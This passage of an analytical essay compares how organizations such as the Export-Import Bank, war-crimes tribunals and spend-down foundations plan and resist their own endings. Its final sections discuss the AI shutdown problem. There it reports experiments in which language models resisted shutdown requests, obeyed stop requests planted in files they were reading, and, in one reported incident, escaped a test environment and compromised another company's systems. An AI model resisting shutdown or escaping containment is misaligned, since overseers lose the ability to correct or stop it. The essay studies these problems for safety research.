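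Russia was in effect claiming that the body would close unless the Council renewed it, and the nine countries that it would continue unless the Council closed it. The clause the nine cite supports them, and the UN has acted on their reading. But their reading is awkward for a temporary body, because any of the Council's five permanent members could keep it open by vetoing a resolution to close it. On Russia's reading, any one of them could close it by vetoing its renewal.

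Russia also objected to the mechanism's refusal in May to release Ratko Mladić, the former Bosnian Serb commander, who had suffered a stroke. tportal's *Rusija kritizirala Haški sud nakon Mladićeve smrti* reports that he later died in The Hague while serving his sentence for genocide and other crimes. This grievance is a reason to be skeptical of Russia's motives, but not to dismiss its complaint about how long the mechanism has lasted. The nine countries themselves want the Council to agree this year on closing the mechanism's two large premises and handing over more of its functions.

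### Successors that people chose to found

Governments gave those successors their work, so none of them had to attract supporters, but private successors usually do. In 1920, a few months before American women won the vote nationwide, the National American Woman Suffrage Association founded the League of Women Voters to help them use it. A rival group, the National Woman's Party, kept its name and turned to campaigning for an equal rights amendment to the Constitution.

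Neither the 9/11 Public Discourse Project nor Drop the Debt could have been mistaken for its predecessor under a new name. The Project had the 9/11 commissioners' reputations but lacked their legal powers and public money, and Drop the Debt took up Jubilee 2000's cause without its famous name.

The Atlantic Philanthropies could fund its successors before it closed. Two of its staff, David Morse and Elizabeth Cahill, asked "How will we have influence after the last check is written?" in an article listed on the foundation's web page *Limited Life Philanthropy*. The page itself preserves a little of that influence. The Atlantic Fellows programmes, which carry the foundation's name and get part of their funding from its final grants, preserve more. One of Atlantic's trustees had criticized an earlier plan as "shadow perpetuity", and the same criticism could be made of the fellowships. But unlike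 the trustees of a perpetual foundation, Atlantic's trustees can no longer tell anyone how to run the programmes.

### How complete was the ending?

A simple test compares the main successor with the old organization at full strength, and gives one point each if the successor took over most of the work, most of the people and most of the money. For a campaign that depended on volunteers or a few prominent members, "people" means its leaders. A score of 0 means the organization ended, and a score of 3 means it mostly continued under a new name.

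The score excludes duties and records, because a careful organization transfers them to another body no matter how completely it closes. It also excludes the name, which is a poor guide to what has survived.

| Organization and main successor | Work | People | Money | Score | What else remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Lottery Commission → licensing department | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Rules, licences, contracts and open cases |
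| Association Against the Prohibition Amendment → American Liberty League | No, a new cause | Yes | Yes, the main donors | 2 | Membership lists |
| Jubilee 2000 → Drop the Debt | Yes | Some | No | 1 | Other debt campaigns |
| 9/11 Commission → 9/11 Public Discourse Project | No, lobbying only | Yes, its members | No | 1 | The published report |
| Suffrage association → League of Women Voters | No, the vote was won | Yes, many leaders | Unclear | 1 or 2 | A network of campaigners |
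| Treuhandanstalt → the same agency, renamed | No, most firms were gone | Unclear | No, it left a deficit | 0 or 1 | Sale contracts to enforce |
| War-crimes tribunals → residual mechanism | No, most trials were over | No | No | 0 | Witnesses, prisoners and archives |
| Resolution Trust Corporation → FDIC | No, about 2% of its assets were left | No, about a quarter of peak staff at most | No | 0 | Unsold assets |
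| Atlantic Philanthropies → Atlantic Fellows | No | No | No, about a twelfth of its grants | 0 | Its name and published lessons |
| Freedom to Marry → none | No | No | No | 0 | Archive and oral history |

The test is crude, since a successor that took 49% of everything would score 0, and a reader could reasonably move several of the campaigns up or down a point. It also ignores whether an organization continued to exist in law, as the Treuhandanstalt did. But it distinguishes two outcomes that "abolished" can describe. Texas abolished its commission but kept nearly all of it, while the tribunals left decades of duties but very little of the original organizations.

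### Does a successor mean that nobody accepted the end?

Many of the repeal campaigners and their donors were fighting the New Deal within nine months, through a new league. Their association had already disbanded when the league began, and the league had to win support for a different cause. This weakens the sceptical view that people who set up a successor haven't accepted the ending and are just carrying on under a politer form.

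The opposite view is that people accept an ending because they know who will look after what they care about. The clearest evidence comes from Texas, where legislators couldn't agree to end the lottery, but every senator voted to abolish the lottery commission once another department would run the games. But the people who accepted this ending were legislators, and the commission's staff had little reason to resist because they were keeping their jobs. The RTC's permanent employees similarly had rights to jobs at the FDIC.

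An early plan for a successor doesn't show whether people wanted a tidy ending or wanted to escape one, because either group would plan ahead carefully. Whether the successor had to win its money and supporters again is a better indication. Donors could ignore the 9/11 commissioners' new project, and suffragists could decline to join the league, but nobody had that choice about the Texas lottery's staff and budget. When supporters can refuse to back a successor, its existence is much weaker evidence that the old organization was trying to avoid ending.

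A successor can also be hard to close. The residual mechanism made it possible to shut two tribunals, but it exists only to deal with what they left. Its staff therefore have a reason to keep the remaining duties, since they lose their jobs if those duties end or move. Gatti Santana's proposal to cut nearly all of the staff suggests that this incentive isn't decisive, although she made it under heavy pressure from the Council. The FDIC had no such incentive, because it would have continued to exist whatever the RTC left it. Leftover duties are therefore usually safer with a permanent body that has plenty of other work, as long as it isn't already as stretched as the Texas licensing department.

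## How planned endings are cancelled, and what prevents it

In 2010 the UN Security Council gave its residual mechanism for criminal tribunals an initial term of four years, and the mechanism is still operating. End dates often slip like this because whoever can extend them allows a little more time for reasons that seem good at the moment, then does the same at the next deadline.

### Why a good date looks bad when it arrives

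Some extensions are a sensible response to news. If the charity that tests wells discovers a new source of arsenic in 2029, its donor might well have wanted it to stay open. Economists use the term "time inconsistency" for a different problem, in which people have a reason to abandon a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. In a 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government that doesn't want houses there can announce that it will never build flood defences. But once people have built the houses, protecting them is the better policy, and people who foresee this will build.

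An end date can have the same weakness. Suppose the charity's 2030 date attracts an extra $1 million from donors who like the idea of a charity that closes. The board expects that closing on time will mean giving up work worth $300,000, so in 2020 the promise is worth $700,000 overall. By 2030 the charity has spent the extra million and only the $300,000 loss remains, so the board would do better to stay open. Donors who expect this won't give the extra million, so the board gains if it can make the date hard to break.

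Legislatures also generally can't bind their successors. If a law forbids anyone to extend an agency beyond 2030, the legislature of 2029 can repeal it like any other law. Lawmakers can also abolish the sunset process itself. Texas nearly abolished its sunset commission in 1993, according to McMurtry, who also describes a bill to make Congress review most federal programmes at least every ten years. The Senate passed it 87 to 1 in 1978, but it never became law.

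A later legislature can't undo everything an earlier one did. In 1795 Georgia's legislature, many of whose members had taken bribes, sold a vast area of western land to speculators. The next legislature repealed the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the US Supreme Court accepted that a legislature can repeal its predecessors' laws, but ruled that Georgia couldn't take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith.

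### The Export-Import Bank

The Export-Import Bank of the United States finances American exports when private lenders won't, or when foreign competitors have their own governments' backing. It grew out of two banks that President Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up in 1934 to finance trade with the Soviet Union and Cuba. Congress gave the bank its present form in 1945 and two years later set it to expire in June 1953.

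The Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026) lists 38 later laws that moved the charter's expiry date or let the bank operate past it. Seven of them came within two months in 1997, including one that kept the bank open for a single day. Some came after the charter had already expired. The 1963 extension was seven weeks late.

The charter expired again on 30 June 2015, although Politico reported that healthy majorities in both chambers had long supported renewal. Conservatives who regarded the bank as corporate welfare kept the renewal bill from being debated in committee. One of them, Jeb Hensarling, chaired the House committee responsible for the bank, and the Speaker, John Boehner, wouldn't overrule him. During the lapse, the bank could manage its existing loans but couldn't make new ones.

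Supporters then had to organize. Several large companies suggested they would move jobs to countries whose export agencies would finance their sales, according to Roll Call's *Ex-Im Bank Rescue Maneuvers Hard to Repeat* (2015). In late September Boehner announced his resignation. Stephen Fincher, a Republican, and Steny Hoyer, a senior Democrat, used the confusion to gather signatures for a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee if 218 House members sign it. The House hadn't passed a bill this way since 2002. It voted 246 to 177 to take up the bill and 313 to 118 to pass it (National Journal, 2015). Congress put the renewal into a highway law, which took effect on 4 December and backdated the new charter to the day the old one had expired.

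Because the bank's charter expired unless Congress renewed it, a minority had been able to stop new lending, but the majority still wanted the bank and the stoppage lasted only five months. The opponents had more success with a less conspicuous obstacle, vacancies on the bank's board. The bank needed three directors to approve large deals and had too few from July 2015 to May 2019. The opponents' partial success left the bank better protected than before. When Congress next renewed the charter, it gave the bank seven years, the longest term yet, and provided for senior officials to fill in if the vacancies recur.

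Researchers disagree about how much economic damage the interruption caused. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that each dollar of lost financing reduced US exports by $4.50. Another found that sales at Boeing, historically the bank's largest user, fell only modestly, and a third found little effect on exports in general. These results can all be true, since a firm that loses its financing can be badly hurt while other exporters make up for its lost sales. The studies also cover the years of vacancies, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the five-month lapse alone.

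The US Exim Bank's current charter expires on 31 December 2026. On 1 December Congress had still not decided whether to renew it, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). A Senate bill would keep the bank open for another ten years, and a House draft for about five. This time the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bank supports renewal, and so does the bank's chairman, who testified for it in March. A coalition of exporters and other interests wrote to Congress through the US Chamber of Commerce in July.

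Congress could also easily give the bank a short extension. It has often used spending bills to add a few weeks or months. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will consider temporary extensions of many expiring programmes alongside new funding.

The bank has also moved beyond its original purpose of financing trade with the Soviet Union and Cuba. In February 2026 its board approved a record loan of up to $10 billion for a national stockpile of critical minerals, which gives the bank new supporters in the year its charter runs out. If the charter lapsed, the bank could continue to manage the loan while it wound up, so even an ending on schedule might take many years.

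### Temporary tax cuts

People who benefit from a temporary tax cut know when it will end and can lobby in advance to keep it. In 2001 and 2003 the US Congress cut income taxes until the end of 2010. It set an end date partly to get around a Senate rule that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority only if they don't add to deficits beyond the period the budget covers, usually ten years. In December 2010 Congress extended the cuts for two years, and in January 2013 it made them permanent for all but the highest earners.

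The 2017 tax law followed the same course. Most of its cuts for individuals were due to end after 2025, but in July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. By then, letting them expire looked like raising taxes. A family whose tax had fallen from $10,000 to $8,500 in 2018 would have had to pay $1,500 more. The Senate adopted this view in its accounts by measuring the cost of an extension against the taxes people were already paying, which made continuing the cuts appear almost free.

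The tax credit for business research lasted even longer on temporary terms. Congress created it in 1981, renewed it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. Companies that claimed the credit had to defend it every few years, which gave their lobbyists steady work. Congress often let it lapse and then renewed it retroactively, paying firms for research they had already done. Those payments could have encouraged the research only if firms had expected the renewal, which would mean the end date did not affect their decisions.

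Beneficiaries don't always manage to save an expiring program. The larger health insurance subsidies that Congress introduced in 2021 expired at the end of 2025, even though millions of people stood to pay more. Democrats had tried to extend them during a 43-day government shutdown that autumn, as NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* recounts, but the Republican majority, which had just made its own tax cuts permanent, was unwilling to continue the subsidies. The Export-Import Bank's supporters, by contrast, had a majority in 2015 and needed only a way to use it.

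### Foundations that changed their plans

Trustees can usually change a foundation's lifespan simply by deciding to. The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation in New York dated from 1969 and had no closing date until 2016, when its trustees decided to spend all its assets over about ten years. In 2023 the trustees of Lankelly Chase, a British foundation, announced that they would give away its endowment of about £130 million within five years, because they had come to see traditional philanthropy as part of the injustice they wanted to end. Neither foundation was following a founder's instructions to close.

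Public examples of the opposite change, in which a foundation announces a closing date and then drops it, are much harder to find. This is only weak evidence that such reversals are rare, because a board that abandons its plan to close doesn't have to announce the decision, and afterwards its foundation looks like any other. Many family foundations that planned to spend down hadn't started doing so and could have changed their plans easily. The case of the trustee who wanted to close his foundation and lost the vote became public only because Ostrower interviewed him.

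A living founder can change the plan too, as Bill Gates did when he moved his foundation's closing date to 2045. He will have much less power to change it again once the foundation has given away its money.

### Which route is hardest to reverse

| What ends the organization | Who can reverse it | What reversal costs | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money runs out | The trustees at first, then only new donors | Raising the money again | The trustees' chance ends when they have promised or paid the last of it |
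| A legal date passes | Whoever can amend the rule | A vote, and any harm from a lapse | Sometimes after the date, if the staff and assets are still there |
| The leaders keep a promise to close | The leaders or their successors | Embarrassment, and perhaps some donors | Dissolution; after that they must found something new |

Spending the money is the hardest safeguard to reverse, for much the same reason that Georgia couldn't recover its land. Once the Atlantic Philanthropies had given away its billions, no vote by its trustees could have recovered them. But this protection comes late, because a foundation that plans to spend evenly over twenty years still has much of its money after ten, and its trustees can stop spending the capital whenever they like.

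A date set by law is far easier to change. The 2015 law extended the Export-Import Bank's charter by replacing "2014" with "2019", although getting the bill to a vote was hard.

Whether a board keeps its promise to close depends on who its members are when the date arrives. Suppose the well-testing charity's board has five members, all of whom originally want it to close in 2030. Extending its life takes three votes, and each new member has a 60% chance of favouring an extension, independently of the others. If each original member has a 50% chance of leaving before 2030, the chance of an extension is about 16%. If all five have left, it is 68%. Requiring four votes instead of three reduces these chances to 3% and 34%. A supermajority rule therefore helps, but replacing the whole board can more than offset it.

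### What makes a date harder to move

Donors can put the closing date in an irrevocable trust, whose terms they can't later rewrite. The trustees can't normally change those terms by themselves either, whereas the board of a nonprofit corporation can often amend its own charter. Courts can still alter a trust if circumstances change in ways the donor didn't foresee, but the trustees have to persuade a judge. Trustees may also get around the date, for example by giving the money to a new charity they control. Donors can guard against this by specifying in the trust who may receive the remaining money.

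A living founder can keep a foundation to its closing date. When Feeney pressed Atlantic for faster exits, few trustees would have claimed to know his wishes better than he did. But a founder with a personality forceful enough to enforce the date can usually change it too.

Announcing a planned ending publicly makes it embarrassing to cancel only if someone would object. A foundation's grantees and staff are the people most likely to notice that it hasn't closed, and most of them will be glad. Freedom to Marry's donors had more reason to object, because they had paid for a campaign that would end when it won. The Dorot Foundation's eight years' notice will do more to prevent a cancellation if its grantees use the time to find other funders, since fewer of them will then need the foundation to stay open longer.

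Letting staff go early makes it harder for an organization to cancel its planned closing. Once Atlantic had let most of its staff go, it would have had to hire and train dozens of people to return to full grantmaking. Early departures also make mistakes harder to fix, as Atlantic found with its grants management team.

If an outsider must approve an extension, the people whose jobs are at stake can't grant it themselves. The 9/11 Commission, for example, had to ask Congress for more time. But an outsider may not be independent. Exporters can lobby Congress when it decides whether the Export-Import Bank survives. The shareholders who vote on a SPAC's extension are in a stronger position because they can take their money out.

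An end date may be least likely to be cancelled if the people who set it still want it when the date comes. The Sedition Act of 1798, which punished false and malicious attacks on the US government, expired on the last day of President John Adams's term. Baugus and Bose don't consider this a sunset provision in the modern sense, because nobody intended to renew it. Adams's party also had a selfish reason to let the law expire, since he had lost the election and his successor could have used it against them.

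### The cost of a date that nobody can move

All these safeguards can also end something too soon. The Export-Import Bank's inspector general found that the lapse and the vacancies had damaged the bank's reputation and its ability to find new business. The Resolution Trust Corporation's lapse in funding did more harm, because many of the failed thrifts it couldn't afford to close kept losing money.

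An outside judge can reduce this cost. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the well-testing charity will need an extra year, which would then be worth $500,000 to the well owners. If the charity doesn't need it, the extra year would waste $200,000. A date that nobody can move costs an average of $100,000 in lost work, while a board that always extends wastes an average of $160,000. A judge who decides wrongly 10% of the time, whether or not the charity needs the year, costs an average of $26,000. The immovable date would be the better choice only if the judge were wrong more than 38% of the time.

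## Whether these precedents help in building AI systems that accept shutdown

The board of the well-testing charity may want another year because there is more work to do. Some researchers expect AI agents, systems that work towards a goal over many steps, to resist shutdown for the same reason. An agent that can achieve more of its goal by staying in operation has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if it doesn't value its own existence.

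Agents with very different final goals may pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because certain things, including survival, are useful for almost any purpose. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI agent that sought survival for this reason would resemble Downs's zealots, who want power partly for the sake of a policy, more than his climbers and conservers.

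### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the word "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such an agent would tolerate or help its programmers' efforts to alter it or turn it off, and wouldn't manipulate or deceive them. It would tend to repair broken safety measures. It would also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changed, and to correct any new agents it created.

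In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks only for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that sat idle until somebody pressed the button would meet the first two requirements, so the difficulty is combining them with the third.

Thornley's first theorem covers situations where the agent can affect only the chance that somebody presses the button. He assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans ahead, and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Under those assumptions, an agent that has a preference between the outcomes with and without shutdown will act to cause or prevent shutdown accordingly.

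Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so the agent's expected value is 7. If the agent can cut that chance to 10%, it will, because its expected value rises to 9.4. If it valued shutting down at 12 instead, it would try to raise the chance. An agent that values the two outcomes exactly equally has no reason to interfere, but almost any change in its circumstances would make those values unequal.

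In an earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley adds that a more patient agent will give up more to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose an agent gains one unit of value at every step and values each step at 90% of the one before. All its future steps are then worth 9 units to it now. At 99%, they are worth 99 units, so the agent would give up far more to keep running.

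### Goals that leave room for an ending

The simplest counterpart to a closing date is a time-bounded objective, which counts only what the agent achieves by a deadline. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of its remedies. If the agent gains one unit per step until step 100, it loses only 5 units if it is shut down at step 95 and nothing if it is shut down after step 100. But it loses 80 if it is shut down at step 20, so it still has a strong reason to resist for most of the time before the deadline. The deadline also has to be part of the goal the agent pursues, which is harder to arrange than a timer that cuts its power.

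Thornley has proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything the agent does and everything that follows. Such an agent prefers ten coins to five in games of the same length, but has no preference between a short game and a long one, however many coins the long one offers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid games. They rewarded the agents for making each possible length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as they could within it, and the agents came close to the maximum on both.

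The main weakness of same-length preferences is lost performance. If the short game offers one coin and the long game ten, an ordinary agent chooses the long game every time, while the neutral one chooses it half the time and averages 5.5 coins. Hudson adds that the method also falls short on safety, because the agent plans for each length as if it were certain, and so would treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed.

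Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose systems whose only final goal is shutdown. If such a system gained a dangerous ability, it would probably use it to shut itself down, which would warn its developers. However, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that can shut down immediately is fairly safe but does no useful work. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests giving the agent a second goal to pursue if it fails to get shut down, or promising to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job at another task.

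Soares and colleagues raised the most serious objection, that a shutdown-seeking agent may manipulate people into shutting it down, since behaving badly could be the quickest way to achieve its goal. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. Conitzer's promise also suffers from the time inconsistency that affects closing dates. Once the agent has done one job well, its owner has a strong incentive to give it another, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to believe the promise.

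Lowering an agent's rewards by a constant can also make it seek shutdown instead of avoiding it. In the theoretical agents of *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), shutdown counts as a reward of zero. An agent that receives 1 at every step while it is running avoids shutdown. If 2 is subtracted from each of those rewards, it receives −1 at every step and seeks shutdown.

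In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a person can press a robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch first. The robot doesn't know how much its plan is worth to the person, an amount *u* that may be negative. If it disables the switch and acts, it can expect the average value of *u*. If it leaves the switch alone and the person judges correctly, the person stops the plan only when *u* is negative, so the robot can expect the average of max(*u*, 0), which is never lower than the average of *u*.

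Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Disabling the switch is worth 2 on average, and leaving it alone is worth 6 if the person never makes a mistake. Mistakes reduce the benefit of deferring, but the robot should still defer unless the person is wrong more than 40% of the time. The argument for letting an outside judge decide whether a charity gets an extension also depended on the judge's error rate. The argument for deferring works only if the robot is already trying to do what the person wants, which Hudson calls a difficult open problem. Even then, a robot that is certain its plan is good will disable the switch unless the person never makes a mistake.

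Hudson tries to avoid that requirement by redesigning the agent's goal. The designer first gives the agent a way to refuse changes to its goal, including shutdown, without giving anything up, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing them by other means. The designer then changes the reward so that, for each action, the agent receives what it would have expected under its old goal if it had refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them.

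For example, suppose that walking straight to a target is worth 10 to an agent that refuses shutdown on the way, and that a detour to block shutdown signals is worth 9. Under the new goal, walking straight there while accepting shutdown earns 10.1, more than any alternative. The agent receives this reward when it chooses, before it acts, and gives no weight to anything later, so being shut down does not reduce its reward. An employer could get the same result by paying an employee everything she would have earned by staying, plus a little more. Few employers could afford that, but an agent's reward is a number that its designers can raise without spending money.

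Hudson claims that the rebuilt goal doesn't reduce performance, and reports that it worked in grid games. In an experiment with language models, applying the idea through the prompt alone drastically reduced evasive behaviour. But the proof covers only goals that don't include their own preservation, and the rebuilt goal gives the agent no strict reason to leave shutdown signals alone if blocking them has no downside for it. Developers would also have to get the agent to learn the rebuilt goal correctly, and Hudson lists imperfect learning as one reason people need to be able to correct agents.

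### How often models refuse to stop

Most of these proposals concern idealized agents. Experiments on language models simply measure how often a model stops when told to.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

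Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found in 2025 that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown completely when the instructions spelled out what to do in order to shut down. Much of the original resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, since the models had a task to finish and no clear order to abandon it. Developers have since replaced all three models.

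Biyani and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. They cut short recordings of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop and observed what a model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorized operator. They ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 50 tasks in each of three settings, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points.

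Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below about 0.3% in every setting.

These rates may make the models look slightly more compliant than they are. On Terminal-Bench, another 6% of responses neither stopped nor did any work on the task, and the researchers didn't count them as non-compliant. The tests also covered only what a model did after receiving a request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored perfectly. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. Other models acting as judges rated the benchmark transcripts as very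 likely to be evaluations, though they were less sure about the SWE-chat transcripts.

Non-compliance was usually much higher in earlier runs, which had no signature check. The table gives the rates for each kind of request, averaged across the seven models.

| Request to stop | SWE-bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | SWE-chat, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
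|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, no reason given | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% |
| Emergency halt by a human overseer | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Urgent incident elsewhere | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 18.3% |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 6.3% | 22.5% |
| Task cancelled | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Budget 95% used | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 31.1% |

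### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that neither the theory nor the experiments support the fear that people couldn't shut down an AI system about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Instrumental convergence shows that survival helps with a given goal, but an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and could lose more by resisting than by stopping. A catastrophe would also set back many goals. Arguing that agents would resist even then requires further premises about what they want and how strongly.

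Thorstad illustrates his objection to Thornley's theorem with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when he asks. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. A request gives the agent new information, because people seldom make urgent requests without a reason. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also care whether it has ignored a request.

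A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to perform optimally in training. Thorstad finds this implausible because models carry lessons over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. Thorstad also points out that Schlatter's experiment used a single task in which nothing terrible could happen, and that the resistance to shutdown that remained after clear instructions came largely from one model.

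Thornley partly addresses this in his paper, where he argues that it would be hard to train agents always to do what people want, or not to tamper with a shutdown button. Thorstad answers that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me." He argues that an agent can likewise fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Biyani and colleagues' results weaken his point about relying on a single task. They used 150 tasks and sessions, and six of their seven models failed to stop at least once after confirming that the request was genuine. But the failure rates were low and the tasks were ordinary programming jobs, so it would take further argument to conclude that such failures could lead to catastrophe.

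Thorstad also objects to the drawbacks of some remedies. He compares an agent with same-length preferences to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The agent likewise ignores its influence over how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, the total number of coins.

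If Hudson's method works as claimed, it overcomes this objection, because the rebuilt agent does as well as the original until somebody asks it to stop. Losing some performance may also be acceptable. A board that closes its charity on time gives up good work too, and people may have trouble stopping an agent that runs longer whenever it could achieve more.

### Matching the parts of a planned ending

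Writers on AI shutdown seldom look to organizations that chose to close. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares stopping an AI system with stopping escalators, process plants and railways, where the main question is who may halt a machine in an emergency. *How to Count AIs* (2026) comes closer, since it describes corporations run by AI agents and treats dissolving the corporation as the real shutdown. The comparison below isn't taken from either work, and nobody has tested it.

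Under a termination default, an agent would stop unless somebody renewed its permission to run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a simple version, a time limit after which an agent shuts down if it has lost contact with the agent directing it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a legal version, in which the expiry of a legal instrument can cancel the credentials of an agent and every sub-agent working for it.

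An automatic ending has an advantage over a request to stop because it works even when the people who could make the request don't know there is a problem. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

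But a termination default doesn't make an agent more willing to stop. In Thornley's setting, the gain from interfering is the reduction in the chance of shutdown multiplied by how strongly the agent prefers to continue. In the earlier example, that was 40 percentage points times 6, or 2.4. If a default raised the chance of shutdown to 95% and the agent could still cut it to 10%, the gain would rise to 5.1. The default therefore helps only if the agent can't influence its own renewal the way licensing boards do.

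Running out of budget is less final for an agent than for a foundation, because the platform's operator can top up the agent's computing budget. A firm cap still works whether or not the agent accepts it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends caps to limit the damage if sub-agents keep running after the main agent stops.

Just telling an agent that its budget is almost gone may backfire. In the runs without a signature check, budget warnings drew the most non-compliance in both settings. In about one in seven of the non-compliant responses to these warnings in the main SWE-bench runs, the agent treated the warning as a deadline and hurried to finish, much as SPAC sponsors rushed to merge before their time ran out.

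If only someone outside the agent can extend its run, the agent has to know who has the authority to stop it or let it continue. Fable 5's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 23% without the signature check and zero with it, although the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. An agent that can't check who has authority may also stop for the wrong people. Biyani and colleagues tested each agent with 32 stop requests planted in files and data it was reading, all of which it should have ignored. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Qwen for none.

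Somebody must also have the legal authority to order a shutdown. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully explained when a stopped system could start again.

The Resolution Trust Corporation was easier to close because the FDIC took over its unfinished work. An agent that cares about a result, but not about producing it personally, might likewise stop more readily if another agent would finish the job. Consistent with this, the three models that the DeepMind researchers tested also stopped resisting when they were told that a more capable system would replace them. But the same message gave a reason for the shutdown, and that reason may have mattered more than the successor.

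An AI agent could also avoid ending by passing its goal and resources to a copy of itself, much as the Texas Lottery Commission's work continued under a successor. *How to Count AIs* similarly notes that AI-run corporations can carry on after one of their agents has stopped. Handing the work to people would be safer. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a holding company takes direct control from the AI system, discloses what it did, distributes the remaining assets according to its stated purpose and publishes the reasons for dissolution.

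A reward for finishing is most like Conitzer's promise of shutdown in return for doing a job reasonably well. That promise would give an agent the same reason to rush that a completion bonus gives the charity's chemist, so somebody would have to check the agent's work.

Unfinished work seems to affect whether current models comply. Depending on the setting, 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses in the main runs put the task ahead of the request, and 5% to 14% included a claim that the task was nearly finished. Non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when models were told that the task was cancelled and that nobody would use the changes. A model has little reason to finish work that nobody wants, just as a campaign has less reason to continue once its cause is settled.

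That pattern is suggestive at best. The gap on SWE-bench, 0.46% for cancelled tasks against 0.57% for direct requests, could easily be chance. The six requests also differed in wording, urgency and apparent source, so the reason for stopping may not explain the different results.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People outlive the organizations they close. Freedom to Marry's staff found other jobs, and a stay bonus keeps an employee in place because she can spend it later. An AI agent may not exist after it is shut down, in which case nobody can reward it for having stopped. This is one reason to give the reward before the agent acts, as Hudson proposes.

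Developers have one advantage over the founders of charities, because they have some influence over an agent's goals. They could try to build an agent without the ambitions that Downs attributed to officials. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns against giving agents such ambitions to make them easier to punish. An agent that valued its own money could have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

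Closures also take years, which gives people time to correct mistakes. Atlantic, for example, replaced its severance formula before most of its staff left. An AI agent may have to stop within seconds, and if it refuses, its operators may not get another chance to fix what went wrong.

Courts can enforce many planned endings. A judge can order trustees to follow the terms of a trust, and trustees who refuse risk their property and reputations. A court can also order a company to switch off its AI agent, but the threat of a penalty won't deter the agent itself unless it cares about the penalty. *Governing AI Agents* adds that switching off an agent may be impractical if businesses depend on it, so the owner may resist too.

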